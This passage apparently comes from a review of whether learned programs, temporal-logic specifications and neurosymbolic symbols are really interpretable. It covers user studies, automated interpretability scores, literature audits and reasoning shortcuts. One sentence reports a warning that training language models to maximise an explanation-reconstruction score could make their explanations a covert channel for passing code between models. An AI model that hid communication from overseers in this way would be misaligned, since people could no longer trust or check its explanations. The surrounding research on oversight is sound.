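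The language models in this study are old, and newer ones may write better explanations. Even so, a high score from a model judge is not evidence that people will learn. Two of the three judges were the models that wrote the explanations.

### Approving plans that can fail

Safety proofs depend on someone having checked that the specification describes what people want. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can make this check. Signal temporal logic (STL) combines numerical conditions with time limits and terms such as "always" and "eventually". Researchers use it to specify what robots may do, and some systems learn STL formulas from data.

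The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods. Each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to take a flag home while avoiding red players, who never moved. A formula described the plans that blue was allowed to follow, and participants chose one of three answers:

1. Every permitted plan wins.
2. No plan can satisfy the formula.
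3. Some permitted plan loses.

Suppose the formula requires only that blue reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40. The third answer is correct, because the formula also permits a route straight into a red player. A reader who imagines a sensible route may approve the formula anyway.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. Half of the cases were valid, so always choosing the first answer would give about 50 per cent, which is better than the average participant did.

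Participants usually recognized valid formulas, but they also usually approved formulas that allowed blue to lose, which accounted for most of their errors. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a real safety check, people with this habit would approve the faulty specifications they are supposed to catch.

Participants were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09, where 0.2 counts as a small effect). The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident either way. Familiarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28).

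The researchers showed each formula in one of three ways: as symbols, as indented English or as a decision tree. Many participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't explain all the difficulty. Neither the length nor the depth of a formula had a significant effect, though all the formulas were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

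Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) then tried to improve people's checking with active learning, a standard teaching method. Checking remained difficult, as they reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*.

### How people misread "until" and "always"

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a better-known relative of STL, describes sequences of states without numerical time limits. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with LTL. They collected likely errors from 90 students, then tested three further groups on translating between formulas and English in both directions.

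| Group | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Every group was better at reading formulas than at writing them, which favours systems that produce formulas for people to read. But the formulas were short, and everyone had some training in LTL.

Many errors involved words that people thought they already knew. In LTL, "red until green" requires green to come on eventually. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 gave at least one answer that allowed red to stay on forever. Others assumed that red must go off when green comes on, which the formula does not require.

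Many readers also assumed an "always" that was not there. They took "If red is on, it will be on three steps later" as a permanent rule, but it applies only to the first moment unless the formula begins with "always". The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving "always" out.

These errors resemble the problem with `if` in the mouse program, where a familiar word has a special meaning that readers cannot tell from the text. A better name can help. One version of the language used `after` to mean "in the next state", which misled students. Greenman and colleagues replaced it with `next_state`, and their data suggest that this was an improvement.

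Practice does not remove the problem entirely. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found mistakes even among experts in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data on whether sequences satisfied a formula, and found that people had more trouble recognising when a sequence did not satisfy the formula than when it did, much like the participants who approved losing plans.

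### How closely this resembles reading a learned program

Like many neurosymbolic programs, the logic rules in the first experiments came from a learning algorithm and have readable primitives. But a person can apply "grandparent" by following links in a family tree, whereas the mouse program requires arithmetic. The experiments on the Island Game, sorting and circuits are less comparable, since participants read explanations based on programs rather than the programs themselves.

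Temporal formulas contain numerical thresholds, but they describe a set of permitted behaviours, while a programmatic policy usually gives one action for each situation. Working out that action should be easier than judging every plan a formula allows. But to judge whether a policy is safe, someone has to consider every situation it might meet, which is close to what Siu's participants had to do. So evidence that people can apply a rule correctly doesn't show that they can spot a program's dangers by reading it.

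### Direct tests of readable policies

Few studies have tested people on programmatic policies themselves. When Trivedi and colleagues had non-experts repair weak programs, the edits greatly increased the reward, which suggests that people understood the programs well enough to find some of their faults.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a small study in which participants saw the image from a driving robot's camera and short logic programs extracted from its neural network, then chose which of two steering angles would come next. They did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the programs were useful. But people can often tell which way a car will steer by looking at the road, so the study needed a comparison group that saw only the image. The paper describes the experiment as minimal and recommends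 more rigorous ones.

Recent work has not filled this gap. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), participants read a policy for an Atari game and worked out what it would do in selected situations. They also watched clips of the original and readable policies and rated how much they trusted each one. *ReShap* (2026) describes the same two tasks in almost the same words, so the two papers may not provide independent evidence. The first task tests whether people can follow one kind of policy but doesn't compare it with another. The trust ratings may reflect how well an agent seems to play, since participants could rate a clip without reading the policy.

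In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people without special training taught a simulated racing car. Everyone could demonstrate good driving, and one group could also give instructions for restructuring the policy. This tests whether people can shape a policy, which is useful, but a person can give good instructions without understanding the resulting policy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents its programs as readable and leaves studies with people to future work.

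### What a fair test would need

Experiments mainly need to compare a learned program with what people would otherwise use. One group would study the program, and other groups would study a decision tree of similar accuracy, a post-hoc explanation of a neural network, or the examples alone. Michie's test includes only the comparison with examples.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that partly follows this design. Each of 15 participants used a decision tree, a decision list and a small neural network to predict an agent's actions in five situations. The researchers timed them and asked how usable each model was. They had limited the network's weights to two possible values to spare participants tedious arithmetic. In practice, people rarely calculate a network's output by hand, so a post-hoc explanation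 would be a more realistic comparison.

The groups also have to be large enough. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If scores vary as much as they did in Siu's experiment, with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 64 people per group. With 29 per group, as in the Island Game, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect would be about 15 points.

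The readers should be the people the program is meant for, such as biologists for the mouse program. The program should be one that a system learned from data, including its numbers. Some questions should cover cases where the program is wrong, so that readers cannot score well by giving the correct answer about the mice instead of predicting the program's output. Researchers should also report the score from always giving the same answer, and ask readers how confident they are.

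Finally, some questions should distinguish readers who understand the program correctly from those whose reading is plausible but wrong. For the mouse program, one such question would be about mice that are 10 units apart and not accelerating, because a reader who takes `if` in its ordinary sense will get it wrong.

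## Substitute measures and audits of the literature

A good experiment on readers takes dozens of people per group and can cover only a few programs. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of programs therefore use measures that a computer can calculate. Such a measure is useful only if it ranks programs in roughly the order that readers would.

### Counting nodes and symbols

The simplest measures are counts. Bastani and colleagues counted the nodes in their decision trees, and Shah and colleagues used a weighted count of grammar rules as their structural cost. *Scheduling That Speaks* limits the depth of its programs to four because large programs are hard to understand. As evidence that its programs are interpretable, it offers this limit, an example program, and a language model's explanation of the example.

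A depth limit can still allow a lot of detail. Each condition in the scheduling language contains six numbers, a constant and five feature weights. If the limit means four levels of conditions, a program could have 15 conditions and 90 numbers. The printed example has two conditions and 12 numbers.

Kohler and colleagues object that a node count is a poor measure of the effort of following one decision, because each decision uses only one path through the tree. A node that makes a simple comparison also counts the same as one that uses a weighted sum of five features.

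Experiments with readers give counts little support. In Siu and colleagues' temporal-logic experiment, formula length and depth did not significantly predict accuracy, and "ancestor" was the hardest of Muggleton's family programs despite its short text. However, Kohler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated models of the same type differently depending on their size. Counts may therefore work better for comparing a small tree with a huge one than for comparing a tree with a program.

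### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis propose a score based on how closely a program rebuilt from an explanation behaves like the original. They call it LINT, and calculate it with several copies of a language model, GPT-4:

1. The first copy receives the program and a description of its language, and explains the program in everyday words. It may mention numbers but may not use programming jargon or go line by line.
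2. A second copy checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new explanation.
3. A third copy receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program. It tries five times to write a program that fits the explanation.
4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original program and the best of the five attempts.

Without the restrictions in the first step, a language model could recite the code instead of explaining it. It could even list all the weights of a neural network, and a network rebuilt from that list would match the original perfectly.

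The researchers first tried the score on ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting a list. They compared these with programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for deliberately unreadable code. Every ordinary program scored 1 and every contest winner scored 0.

They then tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. A search algorithm had written 20 of the policies and people had written 10. To make the policies harder to read, the researchers added code that did not affect play. The table shows how often the rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals, and how often they got the same result against a set of opponents.

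| Policies | Measure | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Learned | Same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Written by people | Same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Written by people | Same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fell as the researchers added more code, as they had predicted. But a policy picked at random from the other learned ones would have chosen the same action 73 per cent of the time. The explanations of the most padded policies did no better than that, so a score of 0.73 is almost no evidence that an explanation is good.

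Counting lines would also have ranked the padded policies correctly, since the padding made them longer. The C programs are better evidence that the score adds something to a line count. In the pair that Bashir and colleagues print, the unreadable program has four lines and the ordinary one has 13, so a line count would favour the unreadable one.

A high score does not prove that the explanation contained all the necessary information. In one printed example, a learned policy trains workers in the direction `Up` and light units in the direction `Left`. The explanation mentions neither direction, yet the rebuilt policy gets both right. The language model may have guessed correctly in one of its five attempts, or found a hint in the description of the programming language.

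Nobody tested whether people understood the high-scoring programs better. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner does, or less about an unusual programming language than its users do. They also advise against training systems to maximise the score, because the explanations could then become a covert way to pass code from one model to the other.

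A language model can also pass on details that a person could not use. For example, an explanation of the mouse program could list all nine parameters, which would let another model rebuild the program exactly but might not help a biologist predict its output. In the circuit experiment of Ai, Langer and colleagues, language-model judges preferred explanations that did not help learners.

The score also depends on which model produces it. A current model could probably explain some of the C programs that GPT-4 failed to explain. Those programs would then score higher without being any easier for people to read, so scores from different years are not comparable.

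### Size and running time

Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that would work for different kinds of policy and be practical for a very large comparison. They distilled expert neural networks into about 40,000 small policies of four kinds: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, small neural networks, and oblique trees, which can test weighted sums of the inputs. About 35,000 of these policies were for simple control tasks, and the rest were for simulated robots and Atari games.

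To compare the policies fairly, the researchers rewrote them in plain Python with every calculation spelled out, a step they call unfolding. They then measured each policy's size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action. Size is a substitute for the effort of reading the whole policy, and running time for the effort of following one decision. These are the two senses of simulatability that Lipton distinguished. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind had almost the same measurements even when their parameter counts were very different.

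One of the unfolded policies controls a car in a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight out, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. With the variables renamed, the policy calculates three scores and picks the action with the highest:

```
push left  =  0.969·position − 30.830·velocity + 0.575
coast      = −0.205·position + 22.592·velocity − 0.630
push right = −0.763·position +  8.237·velocity + 0.054
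```

Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the policy pushes left if the velocity is below about −0.009 and right if it is above that, until the car is close to its top speed. The policy therefore mostly pushes the car the way it is already moving. That strategy fits in one sentence, but a reader has to do some algebra to find it. Replacing the policy's nine numbers with random ones would give a policy of nearly the same size and speed that might follow no sensible strategy.

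Running time is also a poor guide to human effort in arithmetic. A processor takes about as long to multiply two decimals as to compare them, while a person can compare 0.969 with 0.763 at a glance but would need a calculator to multiply them.

The two measures often conflict. Trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see this as support for their method, because the times match earlier user studies that found trees easier to understand than equations, and the sizes match Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree. But when two measures conflict, one of them will match almost any finding about trees and networks. A stronger check would use the measures to predict the results of a new experiment with readers.

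No kind of policy offered the best trade-off between simplicity and reward on every task. A small neural network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at Pong. On the landing task, simplifying policies did not reduce the reward until they became very simple.

In Pong, only policies above a certain level of simplicity reached the target score. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. But a policy doesn't have to be simple to play Pong well, because the expert that all these policies imitated, a large neural network, reached the same target.

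Some tasks, such as Seaquest, were too hard for any of the small policies. Seaquest is an Atari game described by 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. The number of inputs was also the most useful feature for predicting how large and slow a good policy would be.

These results apply to some programmatic policies more than others. The scheduling program is an oblique tree, since it chooses among actions by testing weighted sums. Programs with loops are harder to measure, because their unfolded length changes with the situation. Kohler and colleagues left these programs out, so their comparison does not test the claim that loops let short programs do what trees cannot.

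### What reviewers found in published work

Siu and colleagues examined how authors support claims of interpretability for temporal logic, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) did the same for explainable AI in general. Three reviews cover neurosymbolic systems but do not look specifically for tests on people: *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022), *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2025), and *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Zhang and Sheng, 2024).

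| Review | Sample | What the reviewers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | 59 studies of language systems | Whether the authors reported interpretability | 20 did |
| Colelough and Regli | 158 neurosymbolic papers with public code | Whether the paper dealt with explainability or trustworthiness | 44 did |
| Zhang and Sheng | 191 neurosymbolic studies | The reviewers' own grade for explainability | 184 were in the lowest two of five grades |
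| Siu and colleagues | 25 papers on interpretable temporal logic | Tests on people other than the authors | None |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | Tests on people | Found in 128 |

Hamilton and colleagues asked whether neurosymbolic language systems were meeting five goals, and concluded that "we are not there yet". Reasoning was reported in 34 studies, interpretability in 20, generalisation to unfamiliar conditions in 15, a need for less data in 15, and transfer to new subjects in 12. Only one study reported all five.

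These figures count what authors said about their own systems. A study counts as a yes whether it tested interpretability carefully or only asserted it, and a readable system counts as a no if its authors never mentioned interpretability. The sample also contains few learned programs. One system learns programs in a DSL for extracting answers from web pages, and its paper reports that it needs less data, but not that it is interpretable.

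Colelough and Regli cover a wider range of neurosymbolic work. They began with 1,428 papers, kept the 167 with public code, and had 158 left after reading them. They found that 28 per cent dealt with explainability or trustworthiness, which measures how much attention researchers paid to the subject but not how many of their explanations worked. The review leaves out systems without public code, which may include many companies' systems.

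Zhang and Sheng judged whether a person could read the information passed between a system's neural and symbolic parts, and whether they could follow the system's decisions. Only three studies got the top grade, and all three used logical neural networks, in which each artificial neuron represents part of a logical formula.

Their grades can be misleading for learned programs because they don't separate a program from the method that found it. They gave the second-lowest grade to a system that learns equations from data, partly because a neural network proposes the equations. But the final equation makes its predictions without that network, so a reader can ignore the network. They gave the same grade to a driving system that searches for programs in a DSL, partly because its search algorithm is hard to follow. That grade is easier to defend, since the finished programs can contain neural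 parts.

The temporal-logic review bears more directly on whether anyone tested readers. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned "temporal logic" and a word such as "interpretable". They found 38, of which 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of these cited social science research to support the claim, but none used that research in designing its method. Only one paper explicitly tried to make learned formulas easier to read, by keeping them short, and it offered no evidence that this worked.

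Some of these systems learn their formulas from data, so they are closely related to neurosymbolic programs. But 25 papers is a small sample. If they were randomly selected from a larger literature, finding no tests in them would still be consistent with up to about 11 per cent of papers in that literature including tests.

The review by Suh and colleagues is far larger, but its headline figure, that 0.7 per cent of papers tested their method on people, is probably much too low. The reviewers read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Of the 237 that were on topic, 128 had tested their method on people. The reviewers counted the other 18,000 papers as having no such test. Their list of phrases did not include "user study", so a paper that used only that phrase in its abstract would have been counted the same way.

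Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested on people. Two smaller reviews that they cite found higher rates. One found that about a fifth of 300 papers had evaluated their methods with users, and the other found user tests in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. A third review found no user tests in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. These reviews suggest that most papers skip such tests, but that more papers include them than Suh and colleagues' title implies.

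None of these rates is specific to learned programs. Suh and colleagues searched for either "XAI" or a word such as "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", so a title such as *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* would not match. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers on neurosymbolic programming test their programs on readers.

Even among the 128 papers with tests, the quality of the evidence varies. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation. In some of the papers without tests, researchers argued that their method needed none because it was explainable by design. Researchers often make the same argument for learned programs.

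## Tests of whether the symbols mean what they say

Program size and running time do not measure whether a symbol named `red_light` responds to red lights. This is of little concern in programs such as the mouse program, where fixed code calculates the distance between the animals from their tracked positions. There, "distance" means what a reader expects as long as the tracking is accurate. The concern is greater when a neural network supplies the symbols and the training data label only the final answer, as in the programs that add handwritten digits.

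Marra and colleagues give an extreme example in which a network reads three images of digits and is trained only to make the first two digits add up to the third. Calling every image 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. The system's answers are correct, but its symbols do not have their intended meanings. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term. It argues that if a wrong reading of the input can lead to the right answer, any training method that rewards only correct answers can produce a shortcut.

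### The car and the ambulance

The best-known example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network labels which of the two are present in the camera image, and a hand-written rule turns the labels into "stop" or "go". The only feedback the network gets in training is the correct action. If it labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so its driving doesn't reveal the mistake.

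*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the explanation is wrong even when the car correctly stops for a pedestrian, because the reason given is "red light". This mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network labels a person in the road as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. A formal proof would not catch the mistake, because a verifier could prove that the vehicle stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, while the symbol stays false in front of a real pedestrian.

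### Many meanings for the same labels

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned the problem into one of counting. Let *g* be the facts of a scene, such as "no red light, one pedestrian", and let β be the rule that turns facts into a label. A map α describes what the network reports for each *g*. The system labels all its training data correctly if

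$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The intended solution is α(*g*) = *g*, and every other map that meets the condition is a shortcut. The count assumes that each image determines the facts and that the facts determine the label.

With two yes-or-no facts, the car can face four situations. Only one, with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, means "go", so the network has to report it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can report any of the three for each of them. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. This count assumes the training data already include every situation, so more data of the same kind would not remove any shortcuts. In general, a label shared by *M* situations multiplies the number of maps by *M*^*M*, which is 10 billion for ten situations.

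The network's design can reduce the number of maps that fit the labels. Suppose the label is 1 if two handwritten bits differ and 0 otherwise (XOR). If one network reads both bits together, 16 maps fit. If it reads each bit separately and in the same way, only two fit, the intended one and one that swaps 0 and 1. Replacing XOR with addition also rules out the swap, because the swap would make 0 + 0 come out as 2.

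*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that does this counting before anyone trains a network. For three bits and complete data, it finds 6 maps for AND and 24 for XOR. The paper calls all these maps shortcuts, but the counts evidently include the intended map, because three bits have six possible orders and AND gives the same answer for each. With only one training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, such as a set of sums that still holds after swapping 1 and 2.

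### Right answers from wrong symbols

Training could still settle on the intended meanings by luck. To check whether it did, researchers use datasets with human-labelled concepts, hide those labels during training, and then score the network's symbols against them.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three ways of combining a network with logic: DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks (which use degrees of truth between 0 and 1), and the semantic loss (which penalises a network for breaking the rules). Song and Hoehndorf compared six systems in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026). The table gives F1 scores, except for the 2026 answer scores, which are accuracies.

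| Test | System | Answers | Symbols | Symbols, with concept labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 pairs (2023) | DeepProbLog | 0.851 | 0.001 | – |
| Adding digits, 16 pairs (2023) | Logic tensor networks | 0.981 | 0.003 | – |
| Adding digits, 16 pairs (2023) | Semantic loss | 0.993 | 0.002 | – |
| Real driving, 21 concepts (2023) | DeepProbLog | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.605 |
| Simulated driving (2024) | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | – |
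| Adding digits, 4 pairs (2026) | Six systems | 1.00 | 0.27–0.40 | 0.70 |
| Real driving, 6 concepts (2026) | Six systems | 0.77 | 0.28–0.36 | 0.46 |

The 16 training pairs in the first test contain either two even digits or two odd ones. A system can therefore swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 0.1, so scores near zero mean the networks had learned a consistent but almost entirely wrong code.

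The four pairs in the 2026 test are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the system may use only the digits 0 to 4. The network can get the first two sums right only if it reads 0 and 1 correctly. But a network that misreads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 still gets the other two sums right, because 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 + 2 = 6.

The driving results are harder to interpret. Even with concept labels in training, the symbols scored only 0.605 in 2023 and 0.46 in 2026, so many of the errors come from hard images or poor annotations rather than shortcuts. Without those labels, DeepProbLog scored 0.394 in the 2023 test, and the missing labels account for about a third of the gap between that and a perfect score. There are still clear signs of shortcuts, since for some actions DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained.

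Bortolotti and colleagues tested the ambulance rule in simulated traffic. DeepProbLog's score for choosing the right action fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of logic tensor networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The theory predicts these drops, but no system in the comparison had mostly correct symbols, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from shortcuts. A purely neural system based on CLIP, a pretrained image model, had slightly worse symbols (0.43), yet its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. The researchers had to extract its symbols with a post-hoc method, which can add noise.

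### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the 2023 driving test, it produced the concept score of 0.605, while the score for actions fell from 0.714 to 0.682. In the worst case, people must label examples of every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. In the test with 16 pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's symbols scored 0.001 with concept labels alone. They reached 0.880 only after the researchers added a term that encourages a network to use all its symbols equally often.

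A less laborious approach is to label a few typical examples of each concept and assign each new image to the concept with the nearest examples. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), earlier work showed that this avoids shortcuts if the examples of different concepts form separate clusters. Digits form such clusters more readily than the contents of a street scene. Pretrained models could also supply the labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2025 overview that such models can misidentify even basic visual concepts.

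Extra tasks can also narrow down the meanings. Suppose a network has to learn from two examples, a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 fits both. The overview proposes that the network also learn the products, 20 and 6, and states that this leaves only the intended reading. This is wrong, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would be enough, since the first settles 5 and therefore 4, and the second settles 3 and therefore 2.

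Training on products helped in the 2023 experiments, which used three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's symbols scored 0.000 after training on sums, 0.376 after training on products and 0.998 after training on both. Adding a second task requires a second set of labels, and it takes work to find a task that separates the right concepts.

Additional constraints need no labels, but somebody has to know a relevant fact that the rules leave out. For the car, a rule that red and green lights can't appear together would prevent the network from classifying a pedestrian as a red light in any scene with a green one. In the addition example, no rule is missing. A constraint can also be false, as at a junction where one lane has a red light and another has a green one. Song and Hoehndorf therefore use soft constraints, which make a reading less likely without ruling it out.

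On digit addition with complete data, the researchers' symbols scored 0.498, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for other systems. Almost all of the gain came from one constraint on the order of the two digits, without which the score was 0.260. That constraint held because of how they had built the data. When they deliberately added a constraint that favoured a shortcut, the system's readings moved towards that shortcut.

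Changing the network itself takes less work. In the 2023 tests with complete data, 83 to 100 per cent of the trained systems had learned a shortcut, depending on the method, but none had when the network read each input separately. Reading the objects in a street scene separately requires another system to locate them first. This change also does not help with the 16 pairs of digits, where every network already read the digits separately.

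Another option is to require the network to redraw each image from its symbols. This rules out calling every digit 0, but still allows any consistent swap of digits. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical symbol, and reports significantly fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than with methods that pass on probabilities.

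Where shortcuts remain, a system can still show which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks and pushes them to find different solutions. One might label pedestrians as red lights and another do the reverse, while all label green lights correctly. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights. The drawback is having to train five to ten networks, and they can all agree and still be wrong. In the six-concept driving test, a version with three networks had a calibration error (the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy) of 0.184, compared with 0.346 for DeepProbLog. Its symbols were no more accurate, at 0.291 compared with DeepProbLog's 0.309.

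A single ordinary network often cannot express uncertainty about which symbol is which, because it treats the concepts as independent. If a 1 and a 0 are labelled "different", the network should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of 50 per cent each. But if it gives each digit an independent 50 per cent chance of being 1, it also gives "1, 1" a probability of 25 per cent, which contradicts the label. NeSyDM avoids this by using a single, more flexible network that fills in the concepts step by step.

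Human checking is also most useful for the concepts a system is unsure of. Marra and colleagues list correction by users among the remedies, which works only if people understand the concepts and take the time to check them. The 2025 overview reports that asking people about the concepts bears is unsure of takes fewer labels than asking about those an ordinary system is unsure of, because ordinary systems are often confident in symbols that are wrong.

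### When the rule is learned as well

Most of this theory assumes that people wrote the rule and that the rule is correct. A system that also learns its rule can go wrong in more ways. Suppose the task is to report 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. If no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one, a system can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for a 4 followed by a 7 it gives −1 instead of 1.

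Marconato and colleagues call these joint reasoning shortcuts, which can far outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels help less with them, because a system can read every digit correctly and still learn the wrong rule. No known remedy works well in general.

### The right symbols in the wrong program

A program can also fit a user's examples without being the one the user wanted, even when its symbols are sound. Reading the program might reveal this, but in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that inspection is a significant hurdle for people who cannot program. Their tool, SmartLabel, has the user answer questions instead.

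Earlier tools did this too, but they were designed as if every part of a program worked perfectly. Suppose a user wants to crop photographs to the people holding baseball bats, and gives as an example a picture of three players with the three crops it should produce. If the object detector misses the middle player's bat, the correct program produces only two crops. An earlier tool would discard that program because its output doesn't match the example.

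SmartLabel replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that very probably includes the true one, a technique called conformal prediction. It requires some labelled data for measuring how often the network is wrong. In one example, a user wants to count the entries above 5 in a handwritten ledger. The four digits might be 3, then 0 or 8, then 6 or 9, then 7. The user gives the correct count as 2, and four programs could produce it:

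| The program counts digits that are | Possible counts | Possible counts if the second digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Above 6 and below 9 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Above 2 and below 8 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The tool picks the question that eliminates the most programs in the worst case. Asking about the second digit eliminates one program if the answer is 0 and two if it is 8. Asking about the third digit eliminates none if the answer is 9, so the second digit is the better question. The tool continues, sometimes asking for a new example instead of a digit, until all the remaining programs behave alike.

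Barnaby and colleagues tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with handwritten digits. It found the intended program in 98 per cent of them, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods found it in at most 65 per cent. The networks in these tasks were already trained, so `baseball_bat` roughly meant a baseball bat and SmartLabel only had to handle the networks' errors. The language has no operation for holding something, so even the "intended" program for the photographs looks for people *next to* a bat, and would also crop someone standing beside a bat on the ground.

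### Where the trace stops

Even when the program and its symbols are right, a trace covers only the symbolic steps. In the bat program, a reader can follow every step from the detected objects to the crop, but cannot see why the detector missed a bat.

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* describes programs that give written instructions to a language model. It defends this use of the model by comparing it to human perception, which nobody can fully explain either. People routinely follow each other's written instructions without knowing how the brain recognises a wing.

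The comparison holds only if the model follows the instruction. A model asked whether a creature has wings could recognise the species from its colour and give whichever answer leads to the right label. The paper reports that its learned rules also work for people and for other language models. This is good evidence that the text contains enough information to identify the creatures, but it does not show that the original model used that information. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues cites work on language models that extract symbols from an input and write a program that uses them. The symbols can be wrong even when the final answers are highly accurate, a problem called "symbol hallucinations".

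Defenders of these systems reply that a partial explanation is still more than a black box provides. Marra and colleagues point out that users can trace a prediction back to particular symbols, correct the wrong ones, and use the corrections to retrain the model. Other methods can then examine the network on its own. In the car example, a test of the driving would find no fault, because the car is right to stop for a pedestrian, but anyone who compares the entry "red light" with the picture can see that something is wrong. A network that went straight from the image to "stop" would have no such entry to check.

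The reply is convincing where people can check the symbols themselves, as with traffic lights and digits. It is weaker where only a specialist could check them, or where nobody has time to compare them with the input. A reader who sees a red light recorded in the trace, but doesn't see the picture, has no reason to doubt it.

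## Reports from use in science, industry and AI research

Scientists can catch a misleading symbol in a learned program more easily than most readers, because they know the subject and can go back to the data. Several teams report learning something from such a program. One good report shows that this can happen, but not how often, since teams seldom publish the programs they learned nothing from. It also matters who checked the finding and whether a simpler model would have led to it.

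### How experts label mice

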